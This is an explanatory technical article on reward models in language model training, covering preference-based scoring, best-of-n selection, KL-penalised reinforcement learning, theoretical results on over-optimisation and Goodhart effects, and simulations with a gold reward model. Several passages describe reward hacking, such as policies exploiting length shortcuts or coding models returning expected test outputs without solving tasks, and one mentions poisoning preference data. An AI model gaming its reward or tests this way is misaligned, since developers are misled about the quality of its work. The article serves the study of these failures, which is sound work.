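# Reward models as classifiers: robustness, assurance and over-optimisation in language model training

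## What a reward model is and how it steers a language model

A reward model is a learned model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers build reward models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers collect many such comparisons, fit the reward model to them, and then use its scores to train another language model, called the policy, or to filter the policy's outputs. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

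Researchers used automatic scores as training targets before they began learning those scores from preferences. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, recounts how researchers trained translation and summarisation systems on measures of word overlap with a reference text, and how the systems began to produce disfluent text that scored well. Researchers introduced RLHF in 2017 for game playing and robotics. Work on summarisation in 2020 and OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 then made it a standard way to train language models.

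### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model is trained on triples, each containing a prompt x, a response y_w that the annotator chose, and a response y_l that the annotator rejected. Annotators can also rank several responses at once. For InstructGPT, they ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that shuffling them into the data as if they were independent made the reward model overfit, so OpenAI kept all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses.

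The reward model itself starts as an ordinary language model, the backbone. As a language model processes text it computes a long vector of numbers at every position, the hidden state, and its last layer normally turns that vector into probabilities for the next word. A reward model has a different last layer. A linear head, which is just one weight per entry of the vector, multiplies the hidden state h(x,y) at the end of the response and adds up the results:

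$$r(x,y) = w^{\top} h(x,y)$$

The weights w start out random. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe the usual design as a classifier with a projection head, and the training objective supports this description.

That objective rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that observed choices reflect these strengths with some noise. Applied to responses, it makes the chance of one response being preferred the logistic function σ of the difference in scores:

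$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then looks for the weights that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Substituting the linear head gives r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = wᵀ(h(x,y_w) − h(x,y_l)), so the loss is that of a logistic classifier without an intercept, whose input is the difference between two hidden states and whose label records which response won. The only difference from textbook logistic regression is that training also adjusts the backbone, so the classifier learns its own features. Lambert's 2024 Interconnects essay, *Why reward models are key for alignment*, describes the task as "classifying between two classes, good and bad". This slightly overstates what the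 data show, because annotators have not labelled any single response as good, and the chosen response may be the better of two bad ones.

If a reward model gives two responses to the same prompt scores of 3 and 1, the gap is 2, and the model predicts a probability of σ(2) ≈ 0.88 that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring response. The loss on this pair is 0.13 if the annotator did prefer it and 2.13 if the annotator chose the other. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, because the gap is still 2. The training data therefore constrain only the difference between scores, not their level. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt wouldn't affect the loss either. A score of 3 on a poem and 1 on a tax question doesn't imply that the poem is better, and the training data don't establish a score above which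 a response is acceptable.

The loss also never reaches zero. Its slope with respect to the gap is −(1 − σ(gap)), which has a magnitude of 0.88 for a pair that the model ranks wrongly by 2 points and 0.12 for a pair that it ranks correctly by 2 points. Training therefore still pushes towards a wider gap on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. This is one reason to stop early, and according to Lambert the most common practice is a single pass over the data.

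A single number may not be able to represent human preferences. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores reproduce their choices. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists the conditions under which a single utility function can represent someone's preferences and concludes that essentially none of them hold here, because preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, can be cyclic, and have several dimensions that the score reduces to one. Developers also usually discard the strength of a preference by reducing a five-point rating to chosen and rejected. Meta included the strength as a margin in the loss for Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 when the benefit shrank at larger scale.

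### Selecting and training with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n. The developer samples n responses to a prompt from the policy, scores them with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged but requires n generations for every answer. A larger n selects more strongly for a high score.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights instead. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, over and over. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *SWE-Critix* (2026), a paper on training models to assess the work of coding agents, writes it in essentially this form:

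$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the model from which training starts, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from π_ref. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses that the policy now produces. With natural logarithms it is measured in nats. If all these responses are e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as they were at the start, the divergence is one nat. The formula is the same wherever r comes from. In *SWE-Critix*, r is +1 when the model's verdict on a piece of code agrees with the unit tests and −1 when it does not, with no learned score involved.

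For a given reward, the policy π(y|x) that maximises this objective is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). If one response scores 2 points above another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 7 when β = 1 and by about 55 when β = 0.5. Adding a constant to every score leaves the policy unchanged, so the missing zero point does no harm, but the spread of the scores matters because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A response that the starting model almost never gave can still come to dominate, despite the penalty, if its score is high enough.

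Developers differ in how much restraint they apply. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, gives a KL coefficient of 0.001 in the final stage. *GLM-5* (2026), from Z.ai, describes an objective for agent tasks that has no KL term. The method samples several attempts at each task, subtracts their mean reward from each one's reward, and ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since the attempt was generated. Ignoring those tokens limits each update but not the model's total distance from its starting point.

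Reward models can also label the better response in each pair for training methods that learn directly from such pairs, without reinforcement learning.

### Scoring heads, generative reward models and verifiers

Rewards can also come from sources other than the scoring-head model described so far. A generative reward model is a language model that gives its judgement in words or tokens, which a program converts into a reward. Developers can train a model for this purpose. They can also prompt a general model with instructions, the question and the answers, an approach usually called LLM-as-a-judge. A verifier is a rule, test or program that checks the answer. The table adds the most common variants.

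| Source of reward | What it learns from | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring-head model | Pairs of chosen and rejected responses | One score per response |
| Outcome reward model | Answers labelled correct or incorrect | A probability of correctness, usually at every token |
| Process reward model | Labels on single steps of reasoning | A score for each step |
| Generative reward model | Instructions, with or without further training on preferences | A written verdict, converted into a number |
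| Rubric judge | A list of weighted criteria for each prompt | The weighted share of criteria met |
| Verifier | Nothing; a person or program specifies the check | Usually pass or fail |

Much recent training relies on rubrics, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard way to calculate a score from one. Criteria with positive weights describe things the response should do, and criteria with negative weights describe faults. The score is the total weight of the positive criteria the response meets and the faults it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the criteria, ignoring minus signs. For example, a rubric for a medical question might give a weight of 3 to stating the correct dose, 2 to warning about interactions, and −1 to recommending needless tests. A response that states the correct dose, omits the warning and recommends no tests scores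 (3 + 0 + 1)/6, or 0.67. A language model decides whether the response meets each criterion, so its mistakes carry over into the score.

Verifiers have replaced reward models wherever a program can check the answer, especially in mathematics and code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends making the task verifiable whenever possible, because a program returns the same result every time and takes almost no compute, while a learned reward model is "an approximation the policy can find the holes in". This advice doesn't help with open-ended requests, and verification is harder than it suggests. A correct answer can often be written in several equivalent ways, and a strict rule rejects some of them. *Step 3.5 Flash* therefore uses a model to compare answers in science and mathematics, and reports scores 2 percentage points higher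 on average than with a rule-based checker. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) points out that checking for correctness leaves large parts of a response's quality unconstrained. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) warns that models also exploit loopholes in the checks.

For tasks without a checkable answer, practice has shifted within about a year from scalar reward models towards generative ones. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes rule-based rewards, a language model that compares the response with a reference answer, and, for open-ended queries, a conventional reward model trained on human preferences. In early 2026, *GLM-5* still combined rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models, and described the outcome models as efficient but easier to hack. *Step 3.5 Flash* uses a rubric judge for research reports. It scores other open-ended responses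 with a generative reward model that compares each one with a fixed reference response and converts its confidence into a Bradley-Terry win rate. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek abandoned scalar reward models, wrote rubrics for the tasks that are hard to verify, and used the policy itself as the generative reward model, training it to judge and to answer at the same time. DeepSeek's own assessment is that the resulting scores are "highly robust". All four reports come from Chinese developers of open-weight models, and practice elsewhere may differ.

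Mixtures are also common. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on models that predict how an environment will respond to an agent, combines a rubric judge and a rule-based verifier in a 9:1 ratio, with the verifier included to guard against reward hacking. Scoring heads have become less dominant, but a rubric judge is still a learned model whose output the policy optimises, so much of what follows applies to it too.

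### A classifier whose inputs push back

One of the ways classifiers are known to fail is by learning a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right label in the training data without being the reason for it. For reward models, the standard example is length. If annotators tended to choose the more thorough answer, and thorough answers ran longer, the reward model may score answers higher just for being longer. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) reports that a policy trained on the scores of one reward model, GRM-llama-3B, earned higher rewards mainly by writing longer answers. Human evaluators ranked this policy second to last among the models they compared, and often complained that its answers were verbose.

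Classifiers also behave erratically on inputs unlike those they were trained on. In the 2024 essay for Interconnects, Lambert fed a publicly available reward model a sentence one word at a time. "I love to walk the dog" scored 2.3, but adding a comma and "what" lowered the score to −0.2. The unfinished "I love to walk the dog, what do you" scored 2.4, while the complete question scored 1.3. Annotators compare finished responses, so the model had not been trained to score fragments. The example illustrates the problem, though it covers only one sentence and one old model.

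An adversarial example is an input found by searching for a classifier's mistakes. A spammer finds one by rewriting a message until the filter lets it through, and even a filter that is accurate on ordinary mail can be fooled this way. An attacker can also poison the data a model is trained on. For example, a dishonest annotator who always prefers responses containing a certain phrase can train the reward model to score that phrase highly.

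A test on a random sample of inputs predicts an ordinary classifier's performance well, because most of its inputs are produced without regard to how it will classify them. A reward model instead scores responses from a process that favours high scores. Best-of-n keeps only the highest-scoring response, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards whatever has scored well so far, whether or not those scores were correct. An error that raises the score can therefore become common in the policy's output even if it was too rare to show up in a test set, and without anyone intending an attack. *SeekJudge* (2026) reports an example from the training of agents that operate a computer. Over 75 training steps, the pass rate according to one reward model, CUAJudge, rose 25 percentage points more than the pass rate according to a rule-based check of the same attempts.

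This is why the literature distinguishes the proxy reward, which is the reward model's score and what the policy is optimised for, from the true reward, which is what the score is meant to measure. Over-optimisation means optimising the proxy reward past the point where the true reward starts to fall. The *SeekJudge* figures alone would not establish over-optimisation, since the proxy reward can rise faster than the true reward while both are still rising. Hong and colleagues use the term in a narrower sense, closer to overfitting, to mean that the reward model improves on data like its training data but the improvement does not carry over to unfamiliar prompts or responses. This can happen without any policy being trained.

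Reward hacking is the broader term and covers gaining reward in any way the designers would not endorse. A coding model that recognises the unit tests and returns the expected outputs without solving the problem is hacking its reward, even though there is no learned reward model.

Robustness describes how well a reward model's judgements hold up on altered, unfamiliar or adversarial inputs. Researchers call the unfamiliar case distribution shift, and it can come from the prompts or the responses. Hong and colleagues separate four test conditions by whether the prompts appeared in training and whether the responses come from models that supplied the training responses. A reward model can do well on new prompts but badly on responses from a new model. This matters for training a policy because each update changes the policy, so the reward model is continually scoring responses from what is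 in effect a new model.

Assurance is evidence that justifies relying on a reward model for a stated use. The claim has to include the use because some uses require far more of the reward model than others. Training a language model against the reward model's score for thousands of steps requires far more than picking the best of four drafts for a human editor, and a test result that is good enough for the editor may be very weak evidence that the reward model is suitable for the training run.

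## What theory says about optimising an imperfect classifier

### One bad response in 10,000

A hypothetical reward model scores every response to a prompt between 0 and 1. One response in 10,000 is worthless, with a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it the top score of 1. It scores all the others correctly, and their true rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1. This reward model would look excellent in a test, because it ranks 99.98% of random pairs correctly and a random sample of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of containing none of the worthless ones.

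Best-of-n picks a bad response whenever the sample contains one. If p is the share of bad responses, here 1/10,000, the probability of this is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The table gives the consequences for different values of n. Its second column uses the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of picking a bad response | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
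|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.1% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 9.5% | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 63% | 1.000 | 0.37 |

The true reward peaks at about n = 100. Before that, a larger sample mostly helps because it is more likely to contain an excellent response. After that, the growing chance of selecting a bad response outweighs the small further improvements. At n = 10,000, the selected response is worse on average than one chosen at random. The mean proxy reward keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only the scores would not notice the decline.

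Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is open to the same error. The exponential formula for the optimal policy has a one-line proof. Let S(x) be the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses, and let π* be the policy obtained by dividing each term by S(x). Substituting the definition of the KL divergence gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]=\beta\log S(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\|\pi^{*}]$$

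The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

Now suppose that the bad responses score 10β higher than all the others, which for simplicity share one score. The exponential multiplies their weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Their original share of one in 10,000 becomes a weight of 2.2 against 1 for everything else, so they get about 69% of the probability. With an advantage of 5β they would get 1.5%, and with 15β they would get 99.7%. Halving β turns an advantage of 5β into one of 10β, which raises the bad responses from 1.5% of the output to 69%.

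This optimum is where training would end if it could run to completion. In practice, reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy has produced, and a sample of 1,000 responses to this prompt will probably not include a bad one. Best-of-n is closely related to the same optimum. In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Ray Chowdhury (2026) add random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score before picking the highest. They show that as n grows, the resulting policy tends to the KL-penalised optimum, with the scale of the noise replacing β. Ordinary best-of-n is the case without noise.

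### Errors that are only noise

The example depends on one gross error in an otherwise perfect reward model. A more ordinary reward model is slightly wrong about everything. Gao and colleagues describe this case with a proxy reward that equals the true reward X plus an error Z, where X and Z are independent and both follow normal distributions. If a response has a proxy reward of s, its expected true reward is

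$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\big(s-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)$$

The proof uses the fact that if two variables are jointly normal, the expected value of one given the other is a linear function of the other. The slope here is the covariance of X with the proxy divided by the variance of the proxy. Because Z is independent of X, this covariance equals Var(X). Gao and colleagues also give an approximate version in which the error need not be normal but must stay within narrow limits.

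If the error varies as much as the true reward does, the slope is one half. A response that scores 3 points above average is then expected to be only 1.5 points better than average, with error accounting for the other 1.5. The same effect occurs when the student with the best mark in one exam does less well in the next. Selecting for high scores partly selects for large errors, but the slope is positive however much the error varies, so in this model selecting harder never lowers the expected true reward.

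The normal model can also be used to calculate how much KL divergence an improvement requires. Multiplying a normal density by exp(s/β) shifts its mean by its variance divided by β without changing its shape. The proxy reward therefore rises by (Var(X) + Var(Z))/β and the true reward by Var(X)/β. In terms of the KL divergence K, the gain in true reward is ρσ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward and ρ is its correlation with the proxy, so doubling the gain requires four times the KL divergence.

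With a perfect proxy, ρ is 1 and the gain is σ√(2K). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that no method can exceed this in their version of the normal model. They add a second ceiling, which comes from the amount of preference data:

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2qM)\}}$$

Here M is the number of comparisons and q is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2qM are relevant, and the best of that many normal draws lies roughly σ√(2 log(2qM)) above the mean. With q at 1%, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises this ceiling from 3.9 to 4.5 standard deviations, a 14% increase for ten times the data. The calculation assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so that comparing two answers gives no information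 about a third. Reward models are useful because they do generalise from the responses compared to others, and Aouad and colleagues treat q as a rough stand-in for generalisation across prompts. The logarithmic dependence on M is better supported than any particular number the formula gives.

Neither ceiling implies a decline. Gao and colleagues did observe one in simulations, and concluded that either their noise assumptions were wrong or some other mechanism caused it. They mainly suspected what earlier work called extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, a reward model that has learned to use length as a shortcut keeps rewarding longer responses well past the point where extra length helps.

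### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

Normal errors have thin tails, so very large errors almost never happen. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than the exponential e^(−at) for every a > 0. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty may no longer protect the true reward when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

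Their first theorem concerns the proxy reward alone. If the scores of the starting policy's responses are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high mean score and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. To construct one, take all the responses that score above some threshold t and raise their combined probability to c/t. Each of them scores more than t, so together they add at least about c to the mean. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

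$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(\text{score}>t)}$$

For a heavy-tailed distribution, −log P(score > t) grows more slowly than the threshold t, so the penalty, which is −log P(score > t) divided by t, approaches zero as t rises.

Suppose the starting policy's responses score above t with probability 1/t³. With c = 10 and t = 1,000, the new policy produces such responses 1% of the time, compared with once in a billion for the starting policy. This raises the mean score by at least 10, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the starting policy. Raising the threshold to 100,000 reduces the divergence to 0.002 nats, and the mean score still rises by at least 10. If the probability fell as e^(−t) instead, the divergence would be about 10 nats at either threshold.

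Kwa and colleagues also prove that if a quantity is light-tailed, its mean must stay nearly the same under any policy very close to the starting policy. If the true reward is light-tailed and only the error is heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can therefore go to infinity while the true reward stays where it began. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that all the benefit of optimisation is lost, but the theorem does not show the true reward dropping below its starting level.

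Results about distributions of scores extend easily to language models. Text generation only appends tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished response, so for any distribution over whole responses, some policy produces it token by token. It is less certain that training would find such policies. With a fixed β, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both grow without limit. They are more worried about runs that hold the KL divergence at a target value, because a policy can then raise its score by making rare hacks more extreme without increasing the divergence. They argue for this with a toy model but do not prove it.

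The problem also arises without the KL divergence, for example when a developer accepts only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the accepted responses tends back to the average for all responses as the threshold rises. This is because the proxy reward is the sum of the true reward and the error, and a very high sum is almost always due to the term with the heavier tail.

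Kwa and colleagues state that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero. The last step of their printed proof assumes this growth, but the closed-form optimum gives a direct argument when the tails are thinner than any exponential, as normal tails are. Since exp((X + Z)/β) equals exp(X/β) · exp(Z/β), and X and Z are independent, the optimisation acts on the true reward exactly as it would without the error, although the error adds to the KL divergence.

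That argument requires the error to be independent of the true reward. It is not enough for the reward model to have no systematic bias, meaning that its errors average zero at every level of true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example that meets this weaker condition. The true reward is normal with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. An extremely high score almost always comes from a mediocre response with a large error, because large errors are much more common than extremely high true rewards. The paper gives 0 as the limit of the true reward as selection gets stricter. Direct calculation gives 1, because responses near the top of the noisy range need slightly smaller errors to reach a given score, but under either limit the true reward stops growing.

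### Low average error and high regret

Developers cannot observe how a reward model's errors are distributed far out in the tails, but they can estimate its average error on a sample of responses. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) work out how much a small average error guarantees for a single prompt, using three quantities.

- Regret is the mean true reward of some good comparison policy minus the mean true reward of the policy actually obtained.
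- The error ε is the square root of the mean squared difference between the proxy and the true reward, taken over responses from the starting policy.
- The coverage coefficient C compares a policy π with the starting policy and is the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the responses that π produces.

A high coefficient means poor coverage. If 1% of the starting policy's responses are good and the comparison policy produces only those, in the same relative proportions, the coefficient C is 100.

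These quantities are connected by a standard inequality. The mean error under any policy π equals the mean, under the starting policy, of the error times the ratio π/π_ref. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality this is at most

$$\sqrt{C}\cdot\varepsilon$$

In the example with one bad response in 10,000, ε is 0.01, which seems small on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy that always gives a bad response has a coefficient of 10,000, so the inequality allows a mean error of 1, which is also the actual mean error. A low error on the starting policy's responses is therefore compatible with total failure on another policy's. A low enough error does rule out failure, but how low it must be depends on how far the policy may move. Keeping the mean error below 0.1 for every policy with a coefficient of up to 10,000 would require ε to be at most 0.001.

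No method of choosing responses from the scores can remove this problem. Huang and colleagues prove that for any such method there is a true reward and a reward model with error ε for which the regret is at least ¼√C · ε. A simple case shows why a bound of this form must exist. Suppose that a reward model gives the same score to two groups of responses, A and B, each making up a fraction 1/C of the starting policy's output. In one world, A is better than its score by δ and B is worse by δ, and in another the reverse is true. The scores are identical in both worlds, so any method must behave identically in both, and in at least one of them its regret is δ or more. The mean squared error equals ε² when δ = ε√(C/2). With an error of 0.02 and a coefficient of 400, the general bound gives a worst-case regret of at least 0.1.

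A reward model can do well in training and still be dangerous to optimise. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues that starts directly from preference data. It shows that a policy trained on the fitted scores can fail even when the true reward is a linear function of known features and maximum-likelihood training converges on it. Training the policy on deliberately cautious scores instead succeeds if the data cover the relevant responses well enough.

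### Regret and the size of the sample

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues obtain a bound that shows how the damage depends on n. If n is large enough relative to C, then up to a constant factor

$$\text{regret}\;\lesssim\;\frac{R_{\max}\,C\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

where R_max is the largest possible reward and C is the coefficient of the comparison policy. The first term reflects the risk that the sample contains no response as good as those of the comparison policy, and it shrinks as n grows. The second reflects the risk of picking an overrated response. Best-of-n cannot make any response more than n times as likely as it was, so its own coverage coefficient is at most n, and the Cauchy-Schwarz bound becomes √n · ε.

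The second term reflects a loss that can actually occur. For a given n, if the only errors are overratings of size √n · ε on responses with a combined probability of 1/n, the mean squared error is exactly ε². If these responses also score slightly higher than the rest, one of them is selected whenever the sample of n contains one, which happens about 63% of the time. With ε = 0.01 and n = 2,500, one response in 2,500 is overrated by half the scale, and the selected response is on average 0.32 worse than its score. In the example at the start of this section, errors are so rare that the loss up to n = 1,000 is much smaller than the bound.

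Balancing the two terms gives the best value of n, which grows as (C/ε) to the power ⅔. The resulting bound on regret shrinks only as ε to the power ⅔. If a developer cuts the reward model's error to an eighth, this bound falls to a quarter, whereas the unavoidable regret described above falls to an eighth. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot do better than this in general, whatever the value of n. Best-of-n does come close to the unavoidable minimum if the ratio between the comparison policy and the starting policy has a moderate upper limit for every response, not just on average.

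A KL penalty is not a general solution either. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the KL-penalised optimum can miss the minimum for every choice of β. Jain and colleagues show that it reaches the minimum when the errors are normally distributed. In that case, the amount by which the reward model overrates the optimised policy's responses settles at the variance of the error divided by β, the same as in the model of pure noise. So a good theoretical guarantee for the KL penalty may depend on assuming well-behaved errors.

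### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

An alternative to limiting the damage is to look for a proxy that is safe however hard it is optimised. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the reward functions are unhackable, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

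An unhackable proxy is close to impossible for policies that can behave randomly, as language models do. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. The idea is to mix a policy that is best under both reward functions with one that is worst under both, in every proportion. Any third policy ties with one mixture under the true reward and with one under the proxy. If these two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the third policy under one reward function and loses to it under the other, so the proxy is hackable. If they never differ, the two reward functions rank all policies the same way.

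Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is "arguably too strict". It counts disagreements about policies that no training run would reach, and it gives an overlooked good policy as much weight as an overrated bad one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) develops a less strict definition, which considers only proxies correlated with the true reward under the starting policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the starting policy. Even a highly correlated proxy can be hackable. In the example with one bad response in 10,000, the correlation between proxy and true reward is above 0.999, but the policy that maximises the proxy earns no true reward.

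### How well the assumptions fit language models

Kwa and colleagues tested the assumption about tails on two public reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model and Starling 7B-alpha. They looked at the scores of 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, for Starling, of 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify, but nobody would use random tokens as a starting policy.

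Sampling gives little information about very rare responses, so they also searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own responses, and the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to produce it. Giving this sequence 1% of the output would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise the mean score by only 0.02. This is strong evidence that the part of the space they searched contains no enormous scores reachable with little KL divergence, but there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and both reward models are small and date from 2024 or earlier. Testing scores also tests errors only indirectly, although light-tailed scores would be odd if the errors were heavy-tailed.

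Strictly, the scores cannot be heavy-tailed, because a model with a finite context window accepts finitely many inputs and so has a highest score. Rubric judges and pass-or-fail verifiers have fixed limits by design. Limiting the range of the scores rules out an infinite proxy reward, but that is only one of the ways optimisation can fail. The reward model that was wrong once in 10,000 responses also had a fixed scale, and optimisation still ruined its results.

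The least believable assumption is that a reward model's error is independent of the true reward. A reward model that overrates length makes its largest errors on long-winded answers, which are worse because of their length. Kwa and colleagues think such dependence explains the decline that Gao and colleagues saw, since light-tailed, independent errors would not have produced one. This fits with Gao and colleagues' suspicion about unfamiliar responses. Both explanations were made after the fact, however, and Kwa and colleagues mention the alternative that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the public ones do not.

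The regret bounds avoid assumptions about the shape of the errors, but they describe the worst case. Huang and colleagues compared them with practice on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where the true reward is whether the answer is correct. With Mistral-7B as the starting policy and n = 8,192, selection by the OpenAssistant reward model lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems by 12% relative to a single random response, while selection by ArmoRM, a larger reward model, raised it by 64%. On harder competition problems, the OpenAssistant model lowered accuracy by 20% and a third reward model more than doubled it. Sampling thousands of responses is thus harmful with some reward models and very useful with others, and a developer cannot tell from the bounds alone which kind they have. These tasks also favour best-of-n, because right-or-wrong answers satisfy the stricter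 coverage condition under which it is close to optimal, whereas essays and advice, where quality comes in degrees, may not satisfy it.

Applying the bounds to a real system would require numbers that developers rarely have. The coverage coefficient depends on how often the starting policy produces excellent responses, which is hard to know without already being able to recognise them. Huang and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to know the sample size at which over-optimisation begins, especially for each prompt separately. The error ε can also be large even when best-of-n selects the right response, because preference data don't determine the overall level of the scores. In addition, ε is defined on responses from the policy that is about to be optimised, whereas preference data often come from other models. An error rate measured on those data can be used in the formula only if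 the reward model is about equally accurate on both sets of responses.

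## Simulations with a known true reward

The theory describes how optimisation can go wrong, but not how far a developer can optimise against a particular reward model before that happens. Measuring this with human annotators is expensive, because neighbouring stages of optimisation differ so little that each comparison takes many judgements. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the annotators with a large reward model. They defined its score as the true reward, which they could then measure as often as they liked.

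### A reward model in place of annotators

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a stand-in for the true reward, and called it the gold reward model. A policy generated 100,000 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same instruction. The team always labelled the response with the higher gold score as the better one, so the labels had none of the inconsistency of human choices. They kept 10% of the comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

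They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which had no influence on the optimisation. For best-of-n, they drew up to 60,000 samples per prompt. For reinforcement learning, they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. Most of these runs had no KL penalty. They shifted and rescaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and the variance was 1. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

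### Two curves and their peaks

Simple formulas describe the gold score well if the horizontal axis is d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The first is for best-of-n and the second for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Gao and colleagues fitted α and β separately for each method. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score improves at first, and β describes how fast the improvement diminishes. The literature also uses β for the strength of the KL penalty, which is a different quantity.

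For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. It is zero at

$$d=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta}$$

where the gold score is α²/(4β). The whole gain is gone at d = α/β, which is twice as far out and so has four times the KL divergence. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, that is a long way. If the peak came at 54 samples, or 3 nats, the gain would not disappear until 12 nats, or about 440,000 samples.

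For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero at

$$d=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}-1\right)$$

At the peak, the gold score is β times the distance d. The gain falls to zero at d = exp(α/β), where the distance is e times its value at the peak and the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails close to the starting policy.

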